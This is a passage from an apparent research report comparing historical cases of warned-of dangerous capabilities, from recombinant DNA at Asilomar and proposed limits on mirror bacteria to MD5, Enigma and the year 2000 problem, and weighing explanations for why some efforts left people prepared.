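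NIH set the containment levels high and lowered them as evidence came in. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily be turned into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists then tested a version of Pollack's original worry. In a P4 laboratory, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH began to relax its guidelines at the start of 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments with the standard strain needed no special approval.

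### Why the rules held

In 1974 few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments, and the scientists who called for a pause ran several of the best. NIH paid for much of American biomedical research and could withdraw the money from anyone who broke its rules. Waiting also required little sacrifice. The general pause lasted seven months, no company yet had a product to sell, and scientists could continue with most other experiments.

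The small number of laboratories can't fully explain the early action. Few groups worked on fission in 1939, yet Szilard's plan to withhold results collapsed when the Paris group refused. Szilard had no official backing, whereas Berg's group had the support of the National Academy of Sciences from the start and soon had NIH's as well.

The rules came under more strain once prizes and profits were in sight. In early 1977, a San Francisco team racing to copy the rat gene for insulin used a DNA carrier that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers said they destroyed the results and started over with an approved carrier, but the public learned what had happened only months later. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, and companies followed them voluntarily.

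Politicians gave scientists another reason to comply with NIH's guidelines. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for several months while a panel of residents reviewed them. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research in 1977, but none passed. Researchers who disliked the guidelines could expect a law to be harder to relax.

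### What Asilomar left out

Asilomar became the standard example of scientists who saw a danger coming and dealt with it themselves. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) examined whether that story is true, interviewing Berg, his fellow organiser David Baltimore and others. Grace separates fears about laboratory hazards from social and military concerns. The organisers had made much the same division and dealt only with the hazards. Baltimore told the meeting at the start that biological weapons and the alteration of human genes were not on the agenda.

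The narrow agenda made agreement possible in four days. The participants knew a great deal about bacteria and viruses and had no special knowledge of arms control or the ethics of altering people. But no comparable meeting took up the omitted subjects. When Baltimore and Berg met others in Napa in 2015 to discuss editing embryos, they returned to a question put aside at Asilomar forty years earlier.

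Leaving weapons off the Asilomar agenda looks worse in hindsight. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, took effect a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union had signed it in 1972 and then began a huge secret weapons programme, partly to exploit the new genetics. Soviet biologists attended Asilomar. Discussing weapons there probably would not have changed anything, because a government willing to break a treaty was unlikely to follow guidelines written for American grant holders. The better criticism is that such safety rules work only on people who want to avoid an accident.

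Some scientists later thought the whole effort had been unnecessary because the hazard proved so small. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, publicly regretted it. But nobody could have known in 1974 that the hazard was small, and NIH obtained some of the reassuring evidence by doing the suspect experiments under strict containment. Finding out justified a delay of months and then a few years of extra precautions. The lack of accidents does not show that the rules prevented any. Since scientists have worked for decades under much looser rules without an outbreak, most of the experiments were probably safe from the start.

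Critics also objected that scientists had judged the risks of their own work. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they had made public policy in private. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, calling the meeting "incredibly messy and human". According to Campos, the participants started on guidelines only after the lawyers brought up liability, and nobody discussed the people the technology would affect. The organisers could reply that they had invited the press, and that the government later added people from law, ethics and public life to NIH's advisory committee. But those members joined after scientists had decided what counted as a risk.

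Campos helped organise a conference at Asilomar in February 2025 to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting on recombinant DNA. The programme covered some topics the original had left out, including biological weapons. It also covered mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist.

### The case against mirror bacteria

Many molecules have two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and, with minor exceptions, its proteins from left-handed ones. Proteins bind to other molecules largely by shape, so the mirror-image form of a molecule often doesn't fit. Researchers value mirror molecules as possible drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

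A mirror bacterium would be a living cell in which all such molecules were reversed. Scientists would have to make one, because existing life evolves in small steps and can't reverse them all at once.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warns that a mirror bacterium might escape much of the immune defence of people, animals and plants, because immune systems rely at many points on molecules fitting together. Bacteria often pass through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it could not clear a mirror bacterium, the bacterium might multiply in many species without being adapted to any of them. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many of the organisms that eat bacteria might leave it alone.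 In the worst case that the scientists could not rule out, it would spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread fatal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

Scientists assessing mirror bacteria considered and rejected the Asilomar solution of working with weakened strains. A weakened strain might lose its weaknesses through evolution or human error. Even if it didn't, somebody could later remove them, or use the published method to make a strain without them. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and farms, but nobody could deploy them across forests and oceans. The benefits of making mirror bacteria looked small compared with these risks, because scientists can make useful mirror molecules without a mirror organism.

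Adamala and colleagues recommended that governments and institutions not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for it. They also wanted limits on certain precursors, but proposed no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for drugs or other research. They invited others to find flaws in their reasoning.

They estimated that the capability is "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments and major technical advances. Later work commonly gives a range of ten to thirty years, which *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) still used this November. Forecasts of dates that far ahead have a poor record, so the range is better read as a sign that there is time to act than as a schedule.

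### Thirty years from warning to action

The *Science* paper came before any experiment, but years after the idea was first raised. In 1992, after a team reported the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. Biologists did little in response. David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who voted in 2012 against publishing Fouchier's bird flu paper, told Ornes that twenty years earlier the argument had been "almost solely theoretical."

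By 2019 funders were supporting work to make mirror bacteria. That February some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalled that "everybody—everybody—thought this was cool". The foundation then awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million for research whose stated aim was to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

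Glass later noted that nobody at the meeting was an immunologist or an infectious disease specialist. Chemists and cell biologists knew too little about progress in each other's fields to see how plausible a mirror organism was becoming.

Scientists examined the warning seriously because a foundation paid for the work. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had been studying catastrophic biological risks, and in 2019 it began funding biosecurity work by Kevin Esvelt, the gene drive researcher. Esvelt grew worried about mirror life and described the problem to Relman over dinner in February 2022, hoping Relman would point out something he had missed. Relman consulted immunologists, ecologists and other microbiologists, and found that each of them was unaware of some part of the problem. From late 2023, a larger group tried to disprove the concern.

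Several members had strong reasons to want it to be wrong. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had shared in the 2019 funding, and said she was embarrassed not to have raised the risk herself. Glass had spent much of twenty years on synthetic cells, and said that the more he went through the arguments, the more he "started feeling ill". Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that Michael Kay, a biochemist who had hoped to help create mirror life, changed his mind too. Timothy Hand, an immunologist, at first assumed that the body could make antibodies against any shape, but he became concerned when he looked at the earlier steps, in which immune cells have to detect the invader.

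These reversals are stronger evidence than the worry of people who had always disliked the research, since the researchers who changed their minds gave up their own projects. But the reversals don't show that the danger is real, because the group had no mirror bacterium to test and everyone in it relied on the same indirect evidence.

### What funders and governments have done

Participants at the 2025 Asilomar conference signed an entreaty not to create mirror life unless later research gave convincing evidence that the risks would not be severe. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee wanted a worldwide moratorium as a precaution, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists many other steps. Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting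 in January 2025, and conferences followed in Paris in June and Manchester in September. That September, Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in *Science*. In February 2026, an American and a Chinese arms control organisation jointly called for international frameworks to guard against mirror life.

A month later, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* proposed a dedicated global forum to agree on red lines. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not pay for research leading to a mirror microorganism. Britain's public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

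The list makes the support look broader than it is, because much of the activity has a common source. Scientists involved in the *Science* paper founded the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Coefficient Giving and the Sloan Foundation support. The fund organised the Manchester meeting and requested the US National Academies workshop whose proceedings appeared as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Germany's commission and the UNESCO committee are official bodies with their own mandates, so their agreement is stronger evidence that the concern has spread.

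Nearly all of this is advice. A funder can refuse money, as NIH could in 1976, but public funders in the United States, China and Germany have all supported mirror biology, so a laboratory refused in one country might find support in another. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed the paper, according to The Biologist. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* argues that scientific self-restraint will not be enough without lasting policy.

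Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, explain why the Asilomar approach of adjusting rules as evidence arrives would not work well for mirror life. They expect few reliable early warnings, and containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, so governments have no obvious trigger to wait for. The RAND researchers want the United States to commit to never making mirror life, even if it suspects another country of trying, and to involve China from the start. They consider secrecy unworkable and destabilising, and warn that an effort limited to allies could set off a race. Bohr gave Roosevelt and Churchill similar advice in 1944, but the RAND proposal comes before any government has an expensive programme to defend.

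The outcome of the mirror bacteria case is not yet known. Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be working on one. The restraint has hardly been tested, because nobody who could make one has had to decide against it. If mirror bacteria prove impossible to make, or harmless once made, the precautions would look excessive afterwards, as the recombinant DNA precautions did to Watson.

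### Biologists who disagree

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror-image molecules, says mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". In a comment in *Nature*, Zhu (2025) objected that a discussion more than thirty years old had abruptly turned into calls for hard limits on basic research. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin put mirror organisms at "about position 382" on a list of possible harms to humanity, but he wants the discussion to continue.

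Zhu and the *Science* paper agree on more than these remarks suggest, since both support further research on mirror molecules. They differ over some components that might make drug production cheaper but would also bring a mirror organism closer. Adamala would stop short of making one of these, while Zhu thinks its medical value justifies making it and that such a component is still far from a living cell. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva science foundation, argued for a few clear and narrow red lines instead of a sweeping framework, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). Narrow lines would restrict researchers less, but governments would still have to choose between Adamala's position and Zhu's when drawing them.

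Other critics question the biology. Some sugars occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in germs, and the immune system recognises both. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, add that antibodies can recognise a bacterial coating made of mirror-image amino acids. The body would therefore have some defence against mirror bacteria, but they think relying on it would be unwise. Both served on the US biosecurity board during the bird flu dispute. They asked whether making mirror organisms would solve a problem that threatens humanity, whether experts had weighed the risks, and whether anyone could reduce them. They concluded that the risks far outweigh the benefits, and found it reassuring that this debate had begun before any dangerous experiment.

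*Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), a modelling study, offers a more hopeful argument. Mirror bacteria could not use much of the food that ordinary bacteria live on, and Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports that in the models natural cells outcompete them in the wild. The outcome depends heavily on the death rate of each kind. Suppose ordinary bacteria grow by 10 percent a day and lose 10 percent a day, mostly to predators and viruses, while a mirror strain with less food grows by only 5 percent. If the mirror strain also loses 10 percent a day, it dies out. If it escapes predators and viruses and loses only 2 percent, it spreads despite growing at half the speed. Many of the study's models give both kinds the same death rate, so they leave out the advantage that most worried the scientists writing in *Science*. Still, the study shows that a mirror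 bacterium would need that advantage to survive among natural ones.

The most organised dissent comes from Japan. In *Mirror life at the crossroads*, Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues (2026) report on two scientific meetings there. At one, held by a society for synthetic cell research, most participants wanted strict containment but saw no problem with creating mirror entities as long as people could control them. Entities too fragile to live outside the laboratory, for instance, would qualify. One leading scientist thought that even a hundred years might not be enough to make mirror life. At the other meeting, Chikara Furusawa, who studies how microbes evolve, argued that an escaped mirror bacterium might die out before it could adapt, and that the global threat might be relatively low.

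This is close to the Asilomar position. The reply in *Science* is that a safe strain would still show others how to make an unsafe one. Many of those present worked in the field the rules would affect, and Fujiwara and colleagues say that most researchers resisted any red line that might include their own research. Despite their self-interest, they may still be right about how fragile such cells would be.

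Participants also warned that rules on new technology are hard to remove. NIH did loosen its recombinant DNA guidelines within three years, but it could do so because its scientists had tested the suspect bacteria on mice in a sealed laboratory. The *Science* paper rules out the equivalent test for mirror bacteria, and according to notes from the British government's meeting, many of the risks of mirror life will stay unknown "unless it comes into being". A ban might therefore last a long time even if the danger is small.

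Researchers can reduce some of the uncertainty without making a mirror organism. They can expose immune cells to mirror molecules, as both critics and supporters of a ban recommend. MacKenzie and colleagues have proposed using polarised light to detect mirror cells, a method that scientists could develop and test on ordinary cells. Public health laboratories have no way to detect mirror cells, because their present methods recognise only normal molecules.

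## What separated the prepared from the unprepared

Cryptographers published a warning about MD5 eleven years before anyone produced a collision, and companies were still using it years after the collision. Gene drive researchers had eight months' warning and took precautions in time. Comparing all the cases can test the usual explanations for such differences, since an explanation that fits one case often fails in another.

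In the table, lead time runs from the first credible prediction to the demonstration or first harmful use. The last column gives the state of defence and governance when the capability arrived. The bottom two rows, on the year 2000 computer problem and self-replicating nanomachines, are checks.

| Case | Lead time | Route and cost known? | Responsible body | Who paid, who gained | Trigger | Result |
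|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 6½ years, 1939–1945 | Route from 1940; cost far too low | A slow committee for the bomb; none for control | Control would have cost the US its lead and protected everyone | British report, 1941 | Bomb ready, control not |
| Enigma | None: Poland broke it in 1932, Germany found the flaw in 1939 | Route yes; enemy's effort underestimated | Each service for its own machines | Germany would have paid and gained | Captured papers, suspicious losses | Unready |
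| MD5 | 11 years, 1993–2004 | Part of the route; no cost | Each company for its own systems | Companies paid, all web users gained | Forged certificate, 2008 | Late; spies used a collision |
| SHA-1 | 12 years, 2005–2017 | Both | A few browser makers | Companies paid, all web users gained | Published attack, 2005 | Browsers ready, other software late |
| DES and differential cryptanalysis | 16 years, 1974–1990 | Route yes | IBM's designers | IBM paid, users of DES gained | IBM's own discovery | Ready |
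| Quantum attacks | 32 years so far | Route in 1994; cost estimates later | NIST for standards; named US officials since 2026 | Every owner pays; holders of long-lived secrets gain most | Official deadlines | Unfinished |
| Bird flu | 7 years, 2004–2011 | Type of experiment; no cost | NIH had the power but no duty to check | Researchers would have paid, the public gained | Two finished studies | Unready |
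| Gene-edited babies | 3¾ years, 2015–2018 | Both | One hospital committee | Researchers would have paid, children gained | The births | Unready |
| Gene drives | 8 months, 2014–2015 | Route yes; cheap | The laboratories themselves | Laboratories paid a little, the public gained | The inventors' own paper | Confinement ready, rules on release not |
| Recombinant DNA | 2 years to an easy method, 1971–1973; then a pause | Route yes; size of hazard unknown | NIH, from 1974 | Researchers paid, the public gained | The easy method | Ready |
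| Mirror bacteria | 34 years so far | Part of the route; rough cost | Funders, each for its own money | Researchers pay, everyone gains | Scientists' own review | Open |
| Year 2000 problem | 29 years, 1971–2000 | Both | Each organisation for its own computers | Owners paid and gained | The calendar | Ready |
| Nanomachines | 40 years so far | Rough route; no cost | None | Almost nobody has paid | None | No such machine exists |

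Excluding the checks and the two unfinished cases, four of these efforts left people prepared and five did not. Two of the four successes were partial. Browsers dropped SHA-1 in time but other programs lagged, and gene drive researchers confined their experiments but no law covered releasing the animals.

The prepared and the unprepared had similar amounts of warning. The median lead time was seven years for the four that were ready and six and a half for the five that were not. This makes sense because the time needed to prepare varies widely. A laboratory can add a second barrier within weeks, but replacing an algorithm in millions of programs takes years.

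Max Bazerman of Harvard and Michael Watkins call an event a "predictable surprise" if it catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had the information needed to anticipate it. In *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006), Bazerman looks for the causes of such failures in how people think, how organisations divide up work, and how interest groups influence politics. He says that other explanations usually name only one cause. Leaders have to recognise a threat, give it priority and then mobilise resources, and they can fail at any of these steps.

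Bazerman's main example is the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he thinks airlines could have prevented by sealing cockpit doors at a cost of about $1 billion. This is easier to say afterwards, because an official in 2000 would have had many billion-dollar precautions to choose from, and he accepts that nobody knew which attack was coming. But his warning about single causes applies well to the table.

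### Disbelief

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, in a 1962 chapter called *The Failure of Imagination*, distinguished two ways of wrongly dismissing an invention. In a failure of nerve, experts have the relevant facts but refuse to accept where they lead. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a failure of imagination, experts reason correctly from what they know but don't allow for a vital fact that nobody has discovered yet. Clarke's example is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. Within decades, scientists were doing so with the spectroscope, which identifies elements from their light.

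Clarke counted Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy as a failure of imagination, which he thought less blameworthy than a failure of nerve. The German navy came closer to a failure of nerve in July 1944, when its experts said a machine for breaking Enigma was imaginable but didn't conclude that the enemy might have one.

In a later talk, Clarke described the chief engineer of the British Post Office, who saw no need for the telephone because Britain had plenty of messenger boys. The engineer accepted that the telephone worked but could not picture what people would do with it. Many people likewise failed to see how MD5 collisions could be used when the first colliding files, published in 2004, contained only random-looking data.

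Disbelief therefore helps explain why people failed to prepare in the cases of fission before 1940, Enigma and, for a few years, MD5, but not in those of bird flu or gene-edited babies. NIH funded the flu experiments because its advisers thought the virus might evolve to spread between people, and scientists at the 2015 summit assumed that somebody could edit an embryo and implant it. In Bazerman's terms, they recognised the threat but failed at the later steps.

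Some people prepared without being convinced of the danger. Berg did not expect an epidemic, but he held back his experiment because nobody could tell him that the risk was zero. People needed only enough doubt about safety to justify an easy precaution.

### Missing cost estimates

Among these cases, MD5 and SHA-1 come closest to a controlled comparison. The two functions did the same job, often in the same software, and cryptographers warned about both more than a decade before the first collision. Only the SHA-1 warning included a good estimate of the work needed to find a collision, and browser makers dropped only SHA-1 in time. But by then they had other advantages, including their experience with MD5, so the estimate doesn't fully explain the difference.

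Britain set up its bomb committee after Frisch and Peierls estimated that a fission bomb would need little material. Their figure was wrong, but it gave officials something to check and a reason to spend money.

In other cases a good estimate made little difference. It was easy to work out in 2015 that editing an embryo would be cheap, but China still had no enforceable rule on it three years later. Frowein told the German navy how many machine-hours an attack on Enigma would take, and the navy changed only one detail of the rotors. NIH, by contrast, wrote its recombinant DNA rules without any reliable estimate of the hazard. An estimate seems to help most when the people who receive it are already willing to act and need to know how urgent the problem is.

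### Nobody's job

Bazerman points out that several US agencies each held part of the information about the 2001 attacks, but none had the specific task of preventing them. The bird flu experiments and the gene-edited babies fit this explanation well. NIH could have refused to fund the flu experiments, but nobody had to check proposals against the Fink report's list. In Shenzhen, no official had to approve He Jiankui's plan.

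The explanation that the prepared cases had a body able to apply the rules is partly true by definition, because this report counts such a body as part of readiness. The fair test is whether the body existed early enough to use the warning. IBM's designers controlled DES, a few companies controlled the main browsers, and NIH soon took charge of recombinant DNA. Gene drives are an exception, since no authority backed the first precautions, which were easy enough for each laboratory to adopt on its own.

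Several failures also occurred even though a responsible body had the power to act. The German navy ran its own machines and received both the spy's report and Frowein's results. Briggs had a committee, a mandate from the president and the British report, but he filed the report away.

A psychology experiment suggests why people may fail to act even when they see a danger themselves. In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Yudkowsky recounts in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time. When three real participants sat together, nobody reported the smoke in five of eight groups.

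If each member of a group had been as likely to act as a student alone, the chance that at least one of three would report the smoke would have been

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98.

In Latané and Darley's experiment, someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups, or 38 percent. People may have been afraid of looking foolish, or they may have taken the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong. The researchers leaned towards the second explanation.

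The roughly sixty outsiders who knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing behaved much like these groups. So did the flu advisers in 2006, who never seriously raised the risk of misuse. Mirror bacteria were a favourite idea at the 2019 meeting, and everyone there seemed to approve of it. But in 1971, Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object before any group had formed an opinion.

However, a study of video from several countries, quoted on the podcast Skeptoid, found that bystanders usually intervene in real fights and that someone is more likely to help when more people are present. A fight is easy to recognize, whereas smoke from a vent might be steam. Warnings about a capability that nobody has demonstrated are ambiguous like the smoke, so the smoke experiment is probably the better guide to how people respond to them. Still, eight groups of students are limited evidence about governments.

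Yudkowsky applies the experiment to AI. He argues that people who put off working on the risks are waiting for something like a fire alarm, an event that makes it socially safe to show concern. He expects no such event before artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, because people can dispute the meaning of every earlier advance. Even insiders may miss the signs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903.

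Grace (2021) agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to act but doubts that they need an alarm. Concern usually spreads in steps, as a few people speak up, others investigate, and acting becomes less awkward. Grace cites recombinant DNA and the damage to the ozone layer. In the ozone case, early worries prompted a 1976 scientific report, and national bans on the chemicals responsible followed. Real fire alarms don't always make people leave. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the participant surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing.

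The table supports Grace on how concern grows, but that growth can be slow. Worry about mirror bacteria took three decades to spread from a remark by chemists to an organised review. Grace also observes, more usefully, that people build fire alarms in advance. Someone far from any fire, with no reason to feel embarrassed, decides how much smoke will set off the bell and what everyone must do when it rings. Agreeing on a trigger before a capability arrives can likewise spare an official from having to be the first to look frightened.

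### Who paid and who gained

A certificate authority that gave up MD5 bore the cost of switching, but its customers stayed exposed until every competitor had switched too. Quantum attacks on cryptocurrency raise a similar problem, as do experiments with dangerous microbes, where researchers give up work to make strangers safer. Bazerman adds that a small group with a lot to lose usually lobbies harder than a large public whose members each have little to gain, and that leaders rarely earn credit for avoiding a disaster the public never heard about.

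The pause in recombinant DNA research counts against this explanation. The scientists who paused their work gave something up to protect the public, though the sacrifice was small and they had their own reasons to accept rules.

Enigma is harder to explain by saying that one group bears the burden of preparing while another benefits. Germany would have paid for better rotors and gained all the protection, yet officials left a production-ready rotor waiting for at least 21 months. Perhaps the burden was still split, because signals officers would have had the trouble of changing the machines while U-boat crews would have had most of the benefit. That may be right, but almost any decision can be made to fit this explanation if the people involved are divided into small enough groups.

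### Rewards for going first

Ambition worked against caution in three cases. He Jiankui wanted to be first and expected praise for it. In 1939, Joliot-Curie's group feared losing research funding if others published first. A San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used material that NIH had not yet approved.

But the scientists who paused in 1974 were just as ambitious. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter asking for restraint a year after inventing the method everyone wanted to use. They could wait without falling behind because their competitors stopped too, whereas Joliot-Curie, in Paris, had good reason to doubt that everyone else would keep quiet. Rewards for being first seem most harmful when a careful researcher has to wait while others go ahead.

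Cryptography complicates the explanation further, because academics build their reputations by breaking codes and publishing the results. The same kind of reward that hurried He Jiankui led researchers to warn early about MD5 and SHA-1. The explanation also doesn't apply to Enigma, because German cryptographers worked in secret and their superiors were not racing to be first.

### Rules that came after the demonstration

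In 1980 the British technology scholar David Collingridge described the problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can control it fairly easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

Scott and Selin apply the dilemma to He Jiankui's experiment in *What to Expect when Expecting CRISPR Baby Number Four*. They trace the signs back to 2013, when a Chinese team used CRISPR to produce altered rats. Another group announced edited monkeys in January 2014, and that year a researcher told an ethics service at Stanford it was only a matter of time before someone tried a human embryo.

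This evidence fits only half of the dilemma. Control did come late, even though people had the knowledge early on. The same is true of bird flu, since the Fink report had already named that type of experiment in 2004. Foreseen capabilities should be the easy cases for Collingridge, because someone has described the harm before control becomes difficult. Many people were still unprepared, so early knowledge is not enough to ensure preparation.

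The second half of Collingridge's dilemma fits MD5 and Enigma closely, since both became much harder to replace as more people depended on them. Genus and Stirling think readers of Collingridge have neglected his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, limiting how entrenched any one of them becomes, and choosing designs that tolerate mistakes. Protocols that let users swap algorithms would have been one such remedy.

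What prompted people to act explains their readiness better than the lateness of the rules, which mostly restates the result. In all four successful cases, people acted without waiting for the harm they feared, prompted by IBM's private discovery, Wang's estimate, Esvelt's paper design, and Cohen and Boyer's method for moving genes. For bird flu and gene-edited babies, serious rule-making began once the experiment was finished. Fission is an exception, because officials received the British report four years before the first test but used it to build the bomb, not to plan for its control.

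Other early warnings, such as the 1993 paper on MD5, the Fink report and the 2015 summit statement, led to no action. The successful warnings differed from these mainly in who received them. IBM's designers could change the cipher, the browser makers could reject a certificate, and the biologists could stop their own experiments. The officials who received the Fink report had the power to act on it but no instruction to do so.

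### How rare early action is

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts looked for past efforts as difficult as present work on AI risk. It wanted cases with six features:

- The threat is unlike earlier problems.
- Few respected scientists are worried.
- The prediction depends on a complicated argument.
- The remedy is of little use if the threat never appears.
- People get one attempt, with little feedback along the way.
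- Action begins at least fifteen years before the expected event.

It found four examples, all nuclear. Three were Szilard's: his patent, his campaign for secrecy, and the letter he wrote with Einstein. The fourth was Wells's novel, which may not have been an attempt to prevent anything.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) searched more widely but found no clear example of prescient action. A researcher spent about half an hour on each of some twenty leads, scored them out of 10, and found six worth a closer look. More than two-thirds of the scoring weight went to how early people acted and how little feedback they had. Szilard scored 7.24, efforts against antibiotic resistance 7.11, a project on quantum-safe encryption 6.80, the year 2000 problem 5.76 and Asilomar 5.70.

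These scores are rough. For instance, the survey dates the first penicillin-resistant bacteria to more than twenty years after Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning, but doctors had already described resistant strains by 1945. A high score also measures how hard the task was, not how well anyone did it. MIRI concludes that Szilard's secrecy probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered because Germany was so far behind for other reasons.

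None of the efforts in the survey scored above 7 out of 10 for lack of feedback. AI Impacts suggests that useful feedback may be available in most situations, including AI, or that AI may be unusual in offering so little. The cases in the table tend to support the first explanation for readiness in general. NIH could test suspect bacteria on mice, and browser makers had seen MD5 fail. Mirror bacteria are the clearest exception, because their critics want to forbid the test that would settle the question.

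### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits. On 1 January 2000 many programs would read the year as 1900, and would work out the age of someone born in 1980 as

00 − 80 = −80.

The computer scientist Bob Bemer warned about the year 2000 computer problem in print in 1971. Most organisations ignored it until the 1990s, even though its date was certain. They could wait that long because the repair took only a few years. A common estimate puts the worldwide cost of the repair at about $300 billion.

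The case has nearly everything the failures lacked. Everyone knew the deadline. Each bank or airline owned its programs, would lose money if they failed, and could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. Nobody gained by being first to suffer the fault, and anyone who waited for it to appear before responding knew exactly when that would be. The case supports the explanations based on responsibility and on who pays.

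Few serious failures followed, and people have argued ever since about whether the money was well spent. Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia did much less and came through about as well. Defenders reply that those countries depended less on old custom-built software and could buy programs that others had already repaired. People did miss some real faults, including one in a Sheffield hospital computer that miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women the wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

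The defenders are probably right that banks and power companies had to check their systems, since testing exposed many errors. The sceptics have a good case against the most expensive programmes, because owners could have fixed many minor faults after they appeared. The individual repairs were easy even at short notice, which is how AI Impacts saw the whole problem, but finding all the faults was a very large job.

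### Nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If one machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy and every copy did the same, ten hours would allow 36 doublings, and

2³⁶ ≈ 69 billion.

Drexler warned that such machines, if they could live off ordinary matter, might escape and consume the living world. In the book he called this the "gray goo problem".

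Forty years after Eric Drexler described machines that could build things molecule by molecule, nobody has built one. The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued in 2001 that mechanical fingers would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that living cells already assemble molecules precisely, and that Smalley was attacking a design Drexler had not proposed. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix wrote that molecular factories would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. This made accidental runaway copying much less likely, though someone could still try to cause it deliberately.

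Clarke's rule for such disputes was that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong". Someone who followed it in 2001 would have disagreed with Smalley, and so far events have not proved them right. Clarke based the rule on a few memorable mistakes, which are a poor guide to how often experts are wrong. Drexler could still be right, since his book's argument did not depend on a date.

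Preparation took little effort in this case. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, published voluntary guidelines in 2000 that advised against machines able to copy themselves in the wild. The same year, the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed that researchers give up the whole field. If governments had agreed, they might have blocked much useful chemistry to prevent something that still hasn't happened. The table has only one case like this, so it makes early action look more worthwhile than it is. Mirror bacteria resemble Drexler's machines in some ways, but the bacteria would copy the design of cells that already work, so the prediction is considerably firmer.

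### What so few cases can show

Ten of the thirteen cases have a result, counting the year 2000 problem. Suppose an explanation had nothing to do with readiness and matched each result only by the toss of a coin. It would match at least eight of the ten about 5.5 percent of the time. With six such explanations, all independent and all worthless, the chance that at least one would match eight or more is

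1 − (1 − 0.055)⁶ ≈ 0.29.

A good fit could therefore easily be luck. Luck is even more likely than the odds suggest, because many entries in the table were judged by someone who already knew the result. Briggs's committee, for example, could count as a responsible body or as the lack of one, and hindsight makes it tempting to choose whichever suits the story.

The ten cases are not independent, so it might be fairer to count them as five or six. Baltimore and Berg took part in both Asilomar and the Napa meeting, and Esvelt worked on gene drives before warning about mirror life. The browser makers handled SHA-1 well partly because they had learned from handling MD5 badly.

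The way the cases were chosen also matters. In a comment on *Can we know what to do about AI*, the researcher Carl Shulman noted that many of the long-range predictions on a similar list "are known because of their prescience or impact". Such a list cannot be used to estimate how often warnings come true or how often early action works. That would require collecting the warnings of a given year, good and bad, before knowing how they turned out, and following them for decades.

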